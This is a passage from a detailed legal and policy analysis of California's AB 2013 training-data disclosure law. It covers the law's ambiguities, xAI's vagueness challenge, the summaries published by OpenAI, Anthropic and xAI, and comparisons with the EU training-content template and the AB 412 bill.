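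9. Yes. We removed duplicate pages so that the model would not learn them by heart, deleted names and phone numbers from the conversations to protect the testers, and resized the photographs so that the model could process them.
10. The agency gathered the photographs from 2012 to 2024. We and our other suppliers collected the rest from January 2023 onward, and collection is continuing.
11. We first used the photographs in February 2025, the web pages and cookbooks in July 2025, and the other three datasets in November 2025.
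12. Yes. We used synthetic data because our testers' questions covered too few allergies.

The last sentence is voluntary, and so, on a generous reading, is the division by dataset under items 6 and 11. Saltbox answers yes to item 7 even though it deleted names and phone numbers, because a message about a daughter's peanut allergy and the school she attends could still identify a family. Saltbox has not named the agency, the research firm or the maker of the other model. A strict official could object that "a commercial picture agency" describes a type of source without identifying the source, and Saltbox could reply that the law requires only a high-level summary.

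The summary is about three hundred words long. Saltbox could instead have answered every item for each dataset, which would have meant 72 answers and several pages. Both versions cover the same twelve topics, and AB 2013 has no rule for choosing between them.

### How many data points?

The law does not define "data point", so Saltbox had to decide what to count under item 3. It counted records. It could instead have counted documents for text and images for pictures, and reported 41,563,000 documents and 2 million images. Documents can also be counted in different ways. The 60,000 old recipes come from 400 books, and Saltbox could have counted the books. The next table shows how smaller units change the count. The byte counts are based on four bytes per token of text, a common rule of thumb for English, and 500,000 bytes per photograph.

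| Unit | Total | Photographs' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 43.6 million | 4.6% |
| Token | 33 billion | 1.6% |
| Byte | 1.13 trillion | 88% |

The token count is about 760 times the record count, so Saltbox could truthfully report "10 billion to 100 billion data points" while a rival with identical data truthfully reported "10 million to 100 million". A customer would reasonably conclude that Saltbox had used a thousand times as much data. The choice of unit also affects how much of the training data seems to be photographs, which make up almost none of it by tokens but nearly all of it by bytes.

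The text gives some support to counting records. Under item 4, the type of a labelled data point is the type of its label, and people usually label whole pictures or documents, rarely bytes. Goodwin adds that American copyright protects creative expression, not bare data points, so item 5's reference to data under copyright must use "data" broadly enough to include whole works. These arguments are reasonable but not conclusive, because developers of language models usually measure training data in tokens, and a legislature writing about AI in 2024 may have had that in mind.

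xAI's own filings do not use one unit. Its complaint, as Goodwin summarizes it, treats the number of tokens as part of the number of data points. The same complaint, in PPC Land's account, asks how a consumer could know whether a model trained on a thousand road maps is worse than one trained on ten thousand, which treats a whole map as a data point. In its motion, xAI describes a spreadsheet of addresses and emails as a table of data points, and later asks whether the term could mean each byte. This may be the best evidence that the term is ambiguous, although xAI did not present it that way.

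The law doesn't limit how wide a "general range" may be either, though a range of one to a trillion would be difficult to defend as a summary. Ranges that span a factor of ten, like Saltbox's, still let a reader distinguish a small model's data from a large one's, provided that the developer names the unit, which Section 3111 does not require.

### xAI's vagueness claim

xAI argues that uncertainties like these make AB 2013 unconstitutional. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law, and courts have long held that a law must therefore give fair notice of what it requires. The motion takes its test from *United States v. Williams*, a Supreme Court decision of 2008. A law is too vague if a person of ordinary intelligence could not tell what it prohibits, or if it has so few standards that it encourages "seriously discriminatory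 enforcement". Either fault is enough.

Courts apply the test more strictly when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure what the law forbids may keep quiet to be safe. AB 2013 requires speech instead of forbidding it, so a cautious company is more likely to publish too much. xAI argues this and adds that some developers may stop using datasets they fear California will consider biased.

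California replied that the statute gives enough guidance, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). Judge Bernal mostly agreed in his March 2026 order denying the preliminary injunction, though he said he was ruling on a thin record. The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces his answers.

xAI's broadest complaint is about "high-level summary". It says it cannot know whether the state wants 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal conceded that the term "is not the picture of clarity standing alone", but found that the list after it is precise. This deals with the subjects that a developer must cover, and leaves open how much it must write about each. Crowell's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) warns that because "high-level" has no definition, the types of information required are uncertain. That seems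 slightly wrong, since the twelve items specify the types fairly well. It is the depth that is uncertain, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out.

Readers disagree about how much detail the law requires. Mintz (2026) tells clients that developers must reveal the details of their training data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the state, describes the duty as stating what kinds of data a developer used and where they came from, without handing over datasets, algorithms or source code. Each organization has a reason for its reading, because a law firm advising developers prefers to be cautious and an advocate defending the law wants it to look modest. The brief's reading better fits "high-level", which ordinarily means general. A developer therefore has good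 reason to think that 100 pages would be more than the law requires, but has less help in finding the minimum.

xAI also complains that neither "dataset" nor "data point" has a definition. It asks whether a dataset is each collection that a developer retrieves from a broad source, or only a category such as public information on the Internet. Bernal answered that xAI uses "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not alleged that the term is ambiguous by the standards of the industry. The motion even offers a definition: broadly, collections of stored information that developers use to develop and train generative AI.

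This is a good answer to the claim that nobody knows what a dataset is. It does not settle where one dataset ends and the next begins, but that matters less because the law lets developers describe all their datasets together. Bernal's answer is less convincing for "data point", because the choice of unit can change the published number by a factor of several hundred. If xAI can show that engineers at different companies count in different units, it will have the kind of evidence he found missing.

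Section 3111 uses the phrase "including, but not limited to" twice, once before it mentions the summary and once before it lists the twelve items. A developer might therefore have to add a thirteenth topic to the summary or publish something besides the summary, and xAI says it cannot know what else the law requires. Bernal relied on Ninth Circuit precedent that a legal standard is not vague merely because it lacks a list of factors. He reasoned that a law with an incomplete list can probably be clear enough as well.

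However, factors usually help an official or a judge reach a decision, whereas the twelve items are requirements for a developer, which could be sued for omitting an item it could not have identified. But a company that had answered all twelve properly would be a very unappealing target for such a suit, because it could argue with some force that it had no notice of any further requirement. The open-ended wording seems more likely to be used to add an accusation against a company whose summary was already poor.

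Bernal left open whether "development" data includes more than "training" data, and whether the law applies to licensed or incorporated systems. The first question would matter if Saltbox had also tried out 300,000 restaurant menus in an early experiment, found that they were mostly prices, and trained the released model without them. Saltbox would then have used the menus in development but not to train the released model.

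A court could allow Saltbox to leave out the menus, because section 3111 introduces the summary as part of the documentation about data used to train the system. It could also require Saltbox to include them, because courts often presume that a legislature uses different terms to mean different things. The broad definition of "train" narrows the difference between the two terms but doesn't eliminate it.

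Bernal would not consider the question about licensed and incorporated systems in the abstract. He explained that xAI had to face the problem itself because it was bringing an "as-applied" challenge, a claim that the law is invalid in the company's own circumstances. A "facial" challenge is a claim that the law is invalid as written, for everyone.

Bernal wrote that xAI had been clear on this point, which is puzzling because the company called the law vague "both facially and as applied to xAI" in its January motion. xAI may have narrowed its position later, in its reply or at the February hearing. If it did not, the appeal could turn out differently on this point, although a facial challenge is usually harder to win.

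Bernal ended his discussion of vagueness by writing that evidence might emerge during the case that would require a different result. This could include testimony about industry usage and legislative intent, and xAI could also identify licensed systems of its own. How California applies the law would matter too. If the state accepted a general answer from one company but sued another over the same answer, xAI would have an example of the arbitrary enforcement it has so far only predicted.

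His ruling gives developers little help in drafting a summary. He found that xAI had not shown the law to be too vague, and he didn't need to decide what a data point is or whether the menus count to reach that finding. Until a court applies section 3111 to a particular summary, developers will have to choose the reading they can best defend.

### Official guidance and later amendments

The attorney general could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a template, or just an opinion on which unit to count. Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026 that the attorney general had issued no guidance, and none appears to have followed by late November. The signed text, reproduced by AGORA, does not require any agency to write regulations or a standard form. Guidance would also be awkward for the state while the case continues, because its lawyers have told the court that the statute is already clear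 enough, and a detailed explanation might suggest otherwise.

The legislature has amended section 3111 once, through one section of AB 1170, a long bill that tidies up California's codes. The bill became law on July 28, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB1170* (2025). CalMatters' *AB 1170* (2025) describes its changes as nonsubstantive and attributes them to recommendations from the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's own lawyers. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) records the amendment as a separate law, but it is not a new set of disclosure rules.

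The only difference between the 2024 and 2025 versions of section 3111 is that the legislature dropped the word "be" from the ungrammatical phrase "including, but not be limited to". Industry groups had already attacked the phrase as too open-ended, but the correction did not change its meaning. The same bill amended section 1798.140, which contains the two privacy definitions, again without changing the substance.

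A more recent bill on AI transparency, AB 2713, does not affect AB 2013. Governor Newsom signed AB 2713 on September 30, 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) shows that it amends section 22757.3.1 of the Business and Professions Code. That section belongs to the California AI Transparency Act, the law on watermarks and detection tools that began as Senate Bill 942. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) explains that the bill deals with provenance data, meaning information about where content came from, and presents the bill as a response to convincing fakes such as deepfake pornography and scams.

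AB 2013 is easy to confuse with the California AI Transparency Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 412 mistakenly attributes section 3111 to the Transparency Act, which could lead readers to conclude that AB 2713 changed the rules for training data. AB 2713 does not amend section 3110 or 3111, which are in a different code from the Transparency Act.

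## What developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all posted summaries by late January 2026. Goodwin wrote that month that many developers seemed to have been waiting for the large laboratories to publish first, and would probably base their own summaries on theirs. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions rather than details about particular datasets.

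### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a page of about 260 words in the company's help centre. It covers all of OpenAI's generative systems together without listing them, and mentions ChatGPT only in a sentence about privacy.

OpenAI lists four groups of sources: public data, partnerships with third parties, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It does not name any partners or websites. It gives the size as "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual content, which could mean anything from two trillion to hundreds of trillions. It says the data is meant to help its systems understand language and the world, a purpose that would fit almost any dataset.

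Goodwin accurately describes OpenAI's page as touching on each of the twelve items, but OpenAI doesn't fully answer some of them. It leaves unclear whether it bought or licensed any data, since a company can "partner" with someone by paying them, trading services or simply asking for the data. On copyright, OpenAI states that its data includes material that "may be protected". With this much public data, some of it almost certainly is, so "may" understates what the company must know.

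OpenAI's page uses the same word for personal information and aggregate consumer information, though here it cites the statutory definitions. It adds that users can keep their content out of training and can ask OpenAI to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses. The page does not offer to remove that information from the training data.

OpenAI reports that it began collecting data in about 2018, is still collecting it, and first used its datasets in 2021. Since the company released GPT-3 in 2020, the 2021 date presumably refers only to systems released since 2022. Even then, it cannot be correct for data that OpenAI collected in 2024. Sokhansanj compared the early summaries in January and found both OpenAI's and Anthropic's general, and OpenAI's "particularly so".

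### Anthropic

Anthropic published a longer document, a PDF that covers its Claude models as a group. Johnston checks much of it against the law in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, written when Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was the company's newest public model. His article examines Anthropic's summary closely and comments only briefly on OpenAI's and xAI's, so it cannot show how well the industry as a whole complies.

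The title of Johnston's article refers to signs that AI wrote the disclosure. The PDF had the headings, colours and bullet points that Claude tends to produce, its title still included the word "DRAFT", and Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classified the whole text as AI-generated. Johnston turns Pangram's claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 into a 99.99% chance that AI wrote the document. That does not strictly follow, because the chance also depends on how common AI-written disclosures are. Given the other signs, he is still very probably right.

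AB 2013 doesn't forbid a company to have a model write its summary, and authorship matters only if nobody at the company checked the result. Johnston gave Claude the statute and asked it to write a deliberately vague policy for a hypothetical laboratory, assuming standard industry practice. Claude produced texts much like Anthropic's, some with nearly identical phrases. This suggests that much of Anthropic's document contains nothing particular to the company. It doesn't prove that Anthropic skipped an internal investigation, because any two answers to the same statute will share some wording.

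His more serious complaints concern individual items:

- **Size.** Anthropic gives "billions of tokens". Johnston points out that Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and estimates that Anthropic's figure is too low by four to six orders of magnitude.
- **Collection period.** Anthropic refers readers to the model card or system card, the technical report that comes with each model. Johnston looked in the one for Opus 4.7 and found no such period.
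- **First use.** He found no dates in the summary or in that system card.
- **Aggregate consumer information.** Anthropic states that its data may include some, to the extent that its sources do. This would be true of any dataset in the world.

The complaint about size is sound, though Johnston overstates the gap. Fifteen trillion is 15,000 times a billion, or about four orders of magnitude more. A gap of six orders would require about a quadrillion tokens, which seems far too many. Even if "billions" means just under a trillion, the figure is too low by a factor of about 15, assuming that Claude's data is about as large as Llama 3's. That is still a poor answer when the law allows general ranges. The missing dates are harder to defend than the size, since the law plainly requires them and a reader who follows Anthropic's own directions doesn't find them.

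Johnston also suspects that Anthropic left out whole sources. In 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, but Johnston reads its summary as listing only web crawling and commercial arrangements with third parties. Anthropic might reply that buying books from a bookseller is a commercial arrangement with a third party. On that reading, the summary would be technically complete, but readers would learn nothing about the books from it.

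The same problem arises with the pirated books that Anthropic downloaded from collections such as Books3 and Library Genesis. The downloads came to light in litigation that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. In its summary, Anthropic says only that the data "may include" material covered by others' intellectual property rights. Item 5 does not require developers to disclose how they obtained such material, so the omission is less clearly a breach than Johnston implies. The word "may" is still a weakness, for the same reason as in OpenAI's summary.

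Johnston's argument about audio is weaker. Anthropic lists text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data, and Johnston asks how Claude can have a voice mode without having trained on sound. He acknowledges that separate speech software might handle voice. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives this explanation some support, because its entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 counts voice dictation as a kind of text input.

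Anthropic is more direct than OpenAI about whether its training data includes personal information. According to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, Anthropic states that the data includes personal information as a by-product of collecting public web pages.

### xAI

xAI (2025) published its summary at the end of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, a PDF dated December 30, 2025. The rest of the framework addresses a different California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and covers catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The summary begins with the heading "xAI Data Disclosure", followed by a statement that xAI issues it under AB 2013. In its brief to the Ninth Circuit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cited pages 10 and 11 of the PDF as xAI's disclosure.

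xAI's disclosure is about 400 words long. It lists the sources of training data as the public Internet, third parties that produced data for xAI, users, contractors, and xAI itself, which generated some of the data. xAI did not train its first model, Grok 1, on user data. The datasets contain "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens", but xAI does not specify whether the tokens represent text, images or sound.

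On intellectual property, xAI avoids the word "copyright". It says that its datasets include public-domain data and datasets that it has "the necessary rights to use", which implies, but does not state, that some of the material is protected. It says it has these rights "including because" it bought or licensed certain datasets. This wording lets xAI answer item 6 while leaving room for other grounds, such as fair use, which permits some copying without permission.

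xAI says its training data may "incidentally" include personal information and aggregate consumer information. The word "incidentally" is hard to reconcile with xAI's list of sources, which includes users, who tell chatbots a good deal about themselves.

xAI is most forthcoming about dates. It has collected data since its founding in March 2023 and continues to do so. It also gives the month in which it began training each of eight models, from August 2023 for Grok 1 to May 2025 for Grok 4.1. These dates are less informative than they look. Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast all have September 2024, presumably because they grew out of the same initial training run, so a reader cannot tell when xAI first used the data that makes Grok 4 different from Grok 3.

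The most obvious source xAI could have named is X, Musk's social network. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act, lists social media posts among the model's data. xAI also says there that it does not train on data from X users who have opted out, which strongly suggests that it trains on data from users who haven't. Grok 4.5 is newer than any model in the California summary, so this doesn't prove that X supplied data for the earlier models. If it did, the California summary covers that data only with the phrases "data from users" or "publicly available Internet data".

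### The three summaries against the twelve items

The table marks an answer as full if it responds to the item's question, even if only in general terms, and as partial if it addresses the subject without answering the question. Anthropic's column is based on Johnston and, for personal information, on the copy of the Wikipedia article. A dash means that neither source covers the item in enough detail to judge.

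| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Partial: four broad groups | Partial: the web and commercial suppliers | Partial: five broad groups |
| 2. How the data serves the purpose | Partial: helps systems understand language and the world | — | Partial: asserts that it serves xAI's aims |
| 3. Number of data points | Full: trillions of tokens | Partial: billions of tokens, almost certainly too low | Full: trillions to tens of trillions of tokens |
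| 4. Types of data points | Partial: four media, nothing on labels | Full: four types, including human preference data | Missing |
| 5. Copyright, trademark or patent | Partial: "may" | Partial: "may" | Partial: claims the necessary rights |
| 6. Bought or licensed | Partial: "partner" | Full: yes, in part | Full: yes, in part |
| 7. Personal information | Partial: "may" | Full: yes | Partial: "may incidentally" |
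| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Partial: "may" | Partial: if the sources do | Partial: "may incidentally" |
| 9. Cleaning and its purpose | Full: for performance and accuracy | — | Full: to prepare data for each stage of training |
| 10. Collection period | Full: about 2018 onward | Partial: refers to model cards | Full: March 2023 onward |
| 11. Dates of first use | Partial: 2021 for everything | Missing | Full: a month for each of eight models |
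| 12. Synthetic data | Full: yes | — | Full: yes, to improve the models |

By this count, xAI answers six items fully and OpenAI four, although xAI went to court to avoid answering. One could count "may" as a yes, since nobody can inspect trillions of tokens one by one, which would give xAI eight full answers and OpenAI seven. That seems too generous for personal information, because a single example is enough for a yes.

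Johnston thinks Anthropic's summary may be the best of the three because it is the longest and in many respects the most detailed. That is a fair judgement of what it adds on types of data, but it is also the only one of the three that gives no date of first use.

No court has reviewed any of these texts item by item. Judge Bernal could rule on standing without listing what xAI's partial summary was missing.

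### A writing assistant and an open model

QuillBot, which makes writing software, uses a question-and-answer format instead. Its *AI Models and Training Data* presents information under section 3111 "and similar, applicable laws" as questions, such as how much data the company uses and whether any of it is under copyright. Each question has its own help page, so customers can go directly to the answer they need.

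Some of those answers are better than the large laboratories'. In *How was your training data acquired?*, QuillBot says it downloaded public and open-source datasets from websites that host training data for academic and industry teams. It doesn't name the sites or datasets, but this is still more specific than "publicly available data" because it shows that QuillBot used collections others had already assembled. Its own specialists annotated user data and wrote more examples. QuillBot also says that its own and other companies' models generated its synthetic data, a detail that OpenAI and xAI leave out of their California summaries.

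QuillBot's *Does the training data include personal or sensitive information?* answers by type of data. Public text, user data and synthetic text may contain personal information, and software replaces certain sensitive fields with placeholders before training. QuillBot removes any personal information that specialists come across in the data they annotate. This is another disclosure that says only "may" for the first group, but it tells users which kinds of data carry the risk and what the company does about each. A developer could organize a summary this way without naming its suppliers.

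The other example comes from Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's laboratory, which released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2026) notes that the short model card links to an even shorter "Training Data Documentation" with "almost nothing of interest in it". The document's title resembles the wording of section 3111, so it may be the company's AB 2013 summary. The company was still willing to reveal the size of the data. Willison reports 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, which is more precise than anything in the three large laboratories' summaries.

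### Google, Meta, Microsoft and the image generators

Several other well-known developers have public filings about their training data under European law, which is separate from AB 2013 and uses a standard form. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares eleven of these filings from nine providers. Meta reported using all six kinds of source on the form for its Muse Spark model: public datasets, licensed data, other private data from third parties, its own crawlers, user data and synthetic data. Google answered only three of the six source questions for Gemini 3 Pro. Microsoft wrote prose in some of the fields that call for a yes or no.

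Bria states that it trained its image generator, Bria 3.2, on 479 million images, all of them commercially licensed. Maynard later found filings for three other image generators, Adobe's Firefly Image Model 5, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 and Meta's Muse Image, but had not yet added them to the comparison.

This shows that these companies can answer questions of this kind, though it doesn't establish what they have or have not posted for California. OpenAI, which appears in both records, is the clearest example. In California it wrote only of partnering with third parties, but in Europe it answered yes to the question about licensed data on the form for GPT-5.5, so it evidently knew the answer to item 6.

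AB 2013 sets no format, so a developer could arguably comply by posting its European filing on its own website, if the filing covered all twelve items. xAI's filing for Grok 4.5 comes fairly close. In it, xAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, and describes the kinds of content in each. xAI also reports that it licensed some data from rightsholders and crawled the web from January 2024 to June 2026. But the filing does not address two of the California items, the date of first use and aggregate consumer information.

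### New models in 2026

Whether xAI needs such an argument depends on where its current California summary is. Each new release needs documentation, and the December 2025 disclosure covers models only up to Grok 4.1. xAI (2026) replaced the framework on June 30, and the new edition no longer contains the data disclosure. Two weeks later, the company released Grok 4.5 in Europe. It may have moved the California summary to another page, but on November 30, 2026, Popular AI still linked to the December PDF as xAI's California disclosure.

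xAI did keep its European filings up to date. It finished the one for Grok 4.5 six days before the model's European release. When it trained Grok 4.5 further to develop Grok 4.6, it revised the filing to add a new source, anonymized workflow data from the coding tool Cursor. AB 2013's rule on substantial modifications should require disclosure of an addition like that if the change was material. The December summary predates Grok 4.6, so it could not have mentioned that model's Cursor data.

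It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has updated its summary. The help page shows only a relative date, such as "Updated: 17 days ago", and an earlier copy with a different stamp has the same wording. At the end of November, Popular AI described the same groups of sources and the same start date of about 2018. The summary names no models and gives no recent dates, so OpenAI may have reviewed it before every release and found nothing to change. xAI's list of models with their dates is more useful to readers, but it goes out of date with the next release.

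Anthropic's summary also covers its models as a group. For each new model, the company adds a paragraph on training data to its Transparency Hub. In September 2026, it reported training Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a "proprietary mix" of public Internet data, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic data from other models. These paragraphs could help keep the documentation current, but "proprietary mix" is no more specific than the summary Johnston criticized.

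### Who has published nothing?

According to the copy of the Wikipedia article, several other major developers had not published summaries as of early 2026. Some may have done so since.

Outsiders have no easy way to check whether a developer has posted a summary, because AB 2013 creates no central register and prescribes no title. OpenAI put its summary in a help centre, QuillBot spread its answers over several pages, and xAI attached its summary to a safety framework whose title does not mention training data. Someone who searched xAI's site for a page called "training data summary" could have concluded that the company had ignored the law. Before accusing a developer of posting nothing, an outsider has to search the whole site, including the ends of unrelated PDFs, or ask the company for the link.

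## What the summaries tell users and creators, compared with stricter rules

An illustrator may read a training-data summary to find out whether a company trained on her drawings, and a chatbot user to find out whether it trained on information about him. A hospital may want to know whether a model suits its patients, and a researcher may be looking for illegal or biased material. The summaries that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have posted wouldn't give any of them a full answer, partly because the companies' answers are vague and partly because AB 2013 requires too little.

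### Four readers of a summary

Suppose the illustrator has posted her drawings on a portfolio site since 2015. If a developer names that site and gives a collection period, she can conclude that the developer probably copied some of her work. If the developer writes "publicly available Internet data", as xAI did, she learns only that it may have copied her work, which she could have guessed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote in June 2026 that, even with AB 2013 in force, a copyright holder can find out whether a developer used a specific work only by suing. They added that many artists could not consider suing some of the world's wealthiest corporations.

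A summary that named its sources could still help her if she sued. She would have to prove copying, because two artists who work independently may each hold a copyright in similar or even identical pictures. Without direct evidence, she would need to show that the developer had access to her drawings, for instance through a chain of events linking her to the company. A summary that named her portfolio site would supply one link in that chain.

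The man asking about his own data gets slightly more help. If he uses Grok, he can learn from xAI's summary that users are one of its data sources. From OpenAI's page, he can learn something he can act on, which is that he can keep his content out of training. He learns almost nothing about what other people have posted about him, because the correct answer to item 7 is yes for nearly every large model.

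A person who wants a business to delete his information needs privacy law. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that a new law, SB 923, extends Californians' right to deletion from information a business collected from them to information it collected about them. This matters for training data because crawlers take personal details from websites, not from the people themselves. But the privacy act still excludes much public information, and deleting a record does not undo past training.

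The hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters, and many of its patients are elderly and speak Spanish. From a good summary, it might learn that a developer licensed medical text and when the supplier collected it. But none of the twelve items covers the languages in the data or the age or ethnicity of the people it describes. This gap is striking because Irwin's first thought about the subject was of a drug trial on white suburban men.

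The hospital might also want to know whether a model did well on a medical exam because it was trained on the questions. A summary could mislead the hospital, because a developer must count exam questions as training data even if it used them only to test the finished model. The hospital would learn more by trying each model on a few hundred of its own past cases and having doctors grade the letters. Knowing where the training data came from would mainly help the hospital decide which cases to include.

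The researcher learns the least from a summary. It contains no samples, and the law doesn't require developers to say how they searched for illegal images. Under item 9, a developer might disclose that it removed some, if it lists that as a purpose of its cleaning. A summary helps her most if it names a public dataset, which she can then examine herself.

### What researchers found in LAION-5B

That is how the public learned about the abuse images in LAION-5B. The German nonprofit LAION published the dataset, a list of web addresses for more than five billion captioned images, for anyone to download. Developers used it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

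In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory used LAION's own scores for unsafe content to pick out likely entries, then compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images. They found the 3,226 suspected entries that California's legislators heard about the next year. LAION took the dataset offline and later released a cleaned version.

The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million, so a general description of the dataset could not have revealed them. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), by two lawyers who filed a brief against xAI, uses the discovery to argue for transparency laws. It points out that the public knows about the images only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. This is good evidence for opening datasets, which AB 2013 does not require. Openness also had a drawback here, since anyone who downloaded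 LAION-5B received the addresses of the illegal images.

The discovery does show how a summary could be useful indirectly. Once researchers find a problem in a public dataset, anyone can use the summaries to see which products it affects, if developers name their datasets. A phrase like QuillBot's "public and open-source datasets" is too vague for this.

### The EU template

The EU's AI Act requires more names than AB 2013 does. Under Article 53(1)(d), providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, must publish a summary of their training content. They must use a standard form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline".

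The form has three sections. The first identifies the provider and the model, and covers the types of data, the overall size of the data and other characteristics, such as its languages. It also has a space for the version of the summary and links to earlier versions, so readers can see what has changed, which they cannot do with OpenAI's Californian page.

In the second section, the provider covers the six kinds of source that Meta reported using for Muse Spark and names the large public datasets among them. The third section explains how the provider respected website owners' objections to data mining and what it did to remove illegal content.

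The rule on scraped websites is the biggest difference from AB 2013. A provider must list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. For two million domains, that means 200,000 entries. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Because the ranking is by volume, the illustrator is likely to find a big portfolio platform on the list but not a small site of her own.

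The form requires much less detail about data that is not public. A provider states whether it has licensed material from rightsholders, but does not have to name them or give the terms. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* notes that the Commission designed the form with trade secrets and confidential business information in mind. This is sensible because a list of public websites probably reveals less than a list of private deals. AB 2013 does not distinguish between public and non-public data in this way, and leaves every developer to decide how much to say about each source.

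However, the European form can be less informative about size than a Californian summary. Its middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two providers can tick the same box even when one has thousands of times as much data as the other.

datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's data portal, gives the dates. A model that comes onto the EU market on or after August 2, 2025 needs a summary from the start, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027. Under the act's original timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing the duty on August 2, 2026. Until next summer, then, a European may find a full form for a new model and nothing at all for one released in 2024, which AB 2013 already covers.

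### AB 412

A Californian bill, AB 412, took a different approach and would have let copyright owners ask about their own works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member, introduced it in February 2025. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026) gives the last version, dated June 30, 2026, which would have worked as follows:

1. The owner fills in a form on the developer's website, with proof of identity, a signature and the Copyright Office registration number of each work.
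2. The developer searches its training datasets and other records for exact or substantially similar copies, with a method that still works if someone has cropped, resized or converted the file.
3. Within 30 days, the developer sends the owner a list of the works it found.
4. If it fails to, the owner gives notice, and the developer has another 30 days to put things right.
5. The owner can then sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Each day of delay is a separate violation.

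If the illustrator applied on March 1, the developer would have to answer by March 31. If she gave notice on April 1, the developer could still answer by May 1 and owe nothing, so the second period roughly doubles the time it has to answer without penalty. A developer that had sent nothing by the end of May 1 would face 31 daily violations, or $31,000.

The bill covered only works that the owner had registered or begun to register with the Copyright Office, and sound recordings from before February 15, 1972. Owners of unregistered drawings would have had to begin registering them before making a request. An owner could have sent one request per model each quarter, covering any number of works.

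AB 412 would have exempted developers that trained only on material they owned or had licensed for training. It would also have exempted those that trained only on free public datasets, which artists can search themselves. If a third party had published the datasets, this second exemption would have applied only if the developer had disclosed them under section 3111. That condition would have given some developers a reason to name datasets in their AB 2013 summaries.

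The table shows what the four readers could expect from each design.

| Reader | EU template | AB 412 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | Whether the provider took a lot from the site that hosts her drawings | A list of her registered drawings that the developer found in its data |
| Person asking about his own data | Whether the provider trained on user data, and from which of its services | Nothing, unless he owns a registered work |
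| Hospital | Languages, broad kinds of content and a very rough size | Nothing |
| Researcher | Names of large public datasets, the most heavily scraped websites, and steps against illegal content | Nothing, since only an owner can ask, and only about her own works |

AB 412 would have given the illustrator a far better answer than the European form, and the other three readers no answer at all.

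### Is the search possible?

In a letter of June 1, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) argued that nobody could comply with AB 412, partly because the Copyright Office offers no way to search its records automatically in bulk. EFF added that an owner may register a work after the developer has searched the records, or register a group of photographs with few details about each one. It also said that a single website can mix registered and unregistered pictures, with nothing to distinguish them.

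These are strong objections to the May 28 version, which EFF was writing about. It required developers to make reasonable efforts to identify and document the registered works in their data before anybody asked. Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop that duty, according to the Senate privacy committee's analysis. Under the June 30 text, the owner supplies the registration number, so a developer no longer has to work out which of a billion pictures are registered. *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), an EFF post that Techdirt republished two days after the hearing, still describes the old duty.

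One of EFF's points does hold. EFF notes that some owners can register a work without depositing a copy that the public can see. Under AB 412, an owner also need not send the developer a copy in a form suitable for training. A developer with only a registration number would have nothing to compare with its data. It could perhaps ask the owner for a digital fingerprint of the work, because the bill lets it request other information it reasonably needs.

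Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress raised a more technical problem at the Senate privacy committee's hearing on June 8. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), he argued that a fingerprint must identify one work uniquely yet tolerate changes to it, that these aims conflict, and that errors are unavoidable.

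Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 5 billion images and its method wrongly matches one pair in a billion. A search for one drawing would produce about five false matches, and a search for 40 drawings about 200, which an employee could check by eye. If the developer loosens the method to catch more altered copies, and it then wrongly matches one pair in a million, the 40-drawing search would produce about 200,000 false matches.

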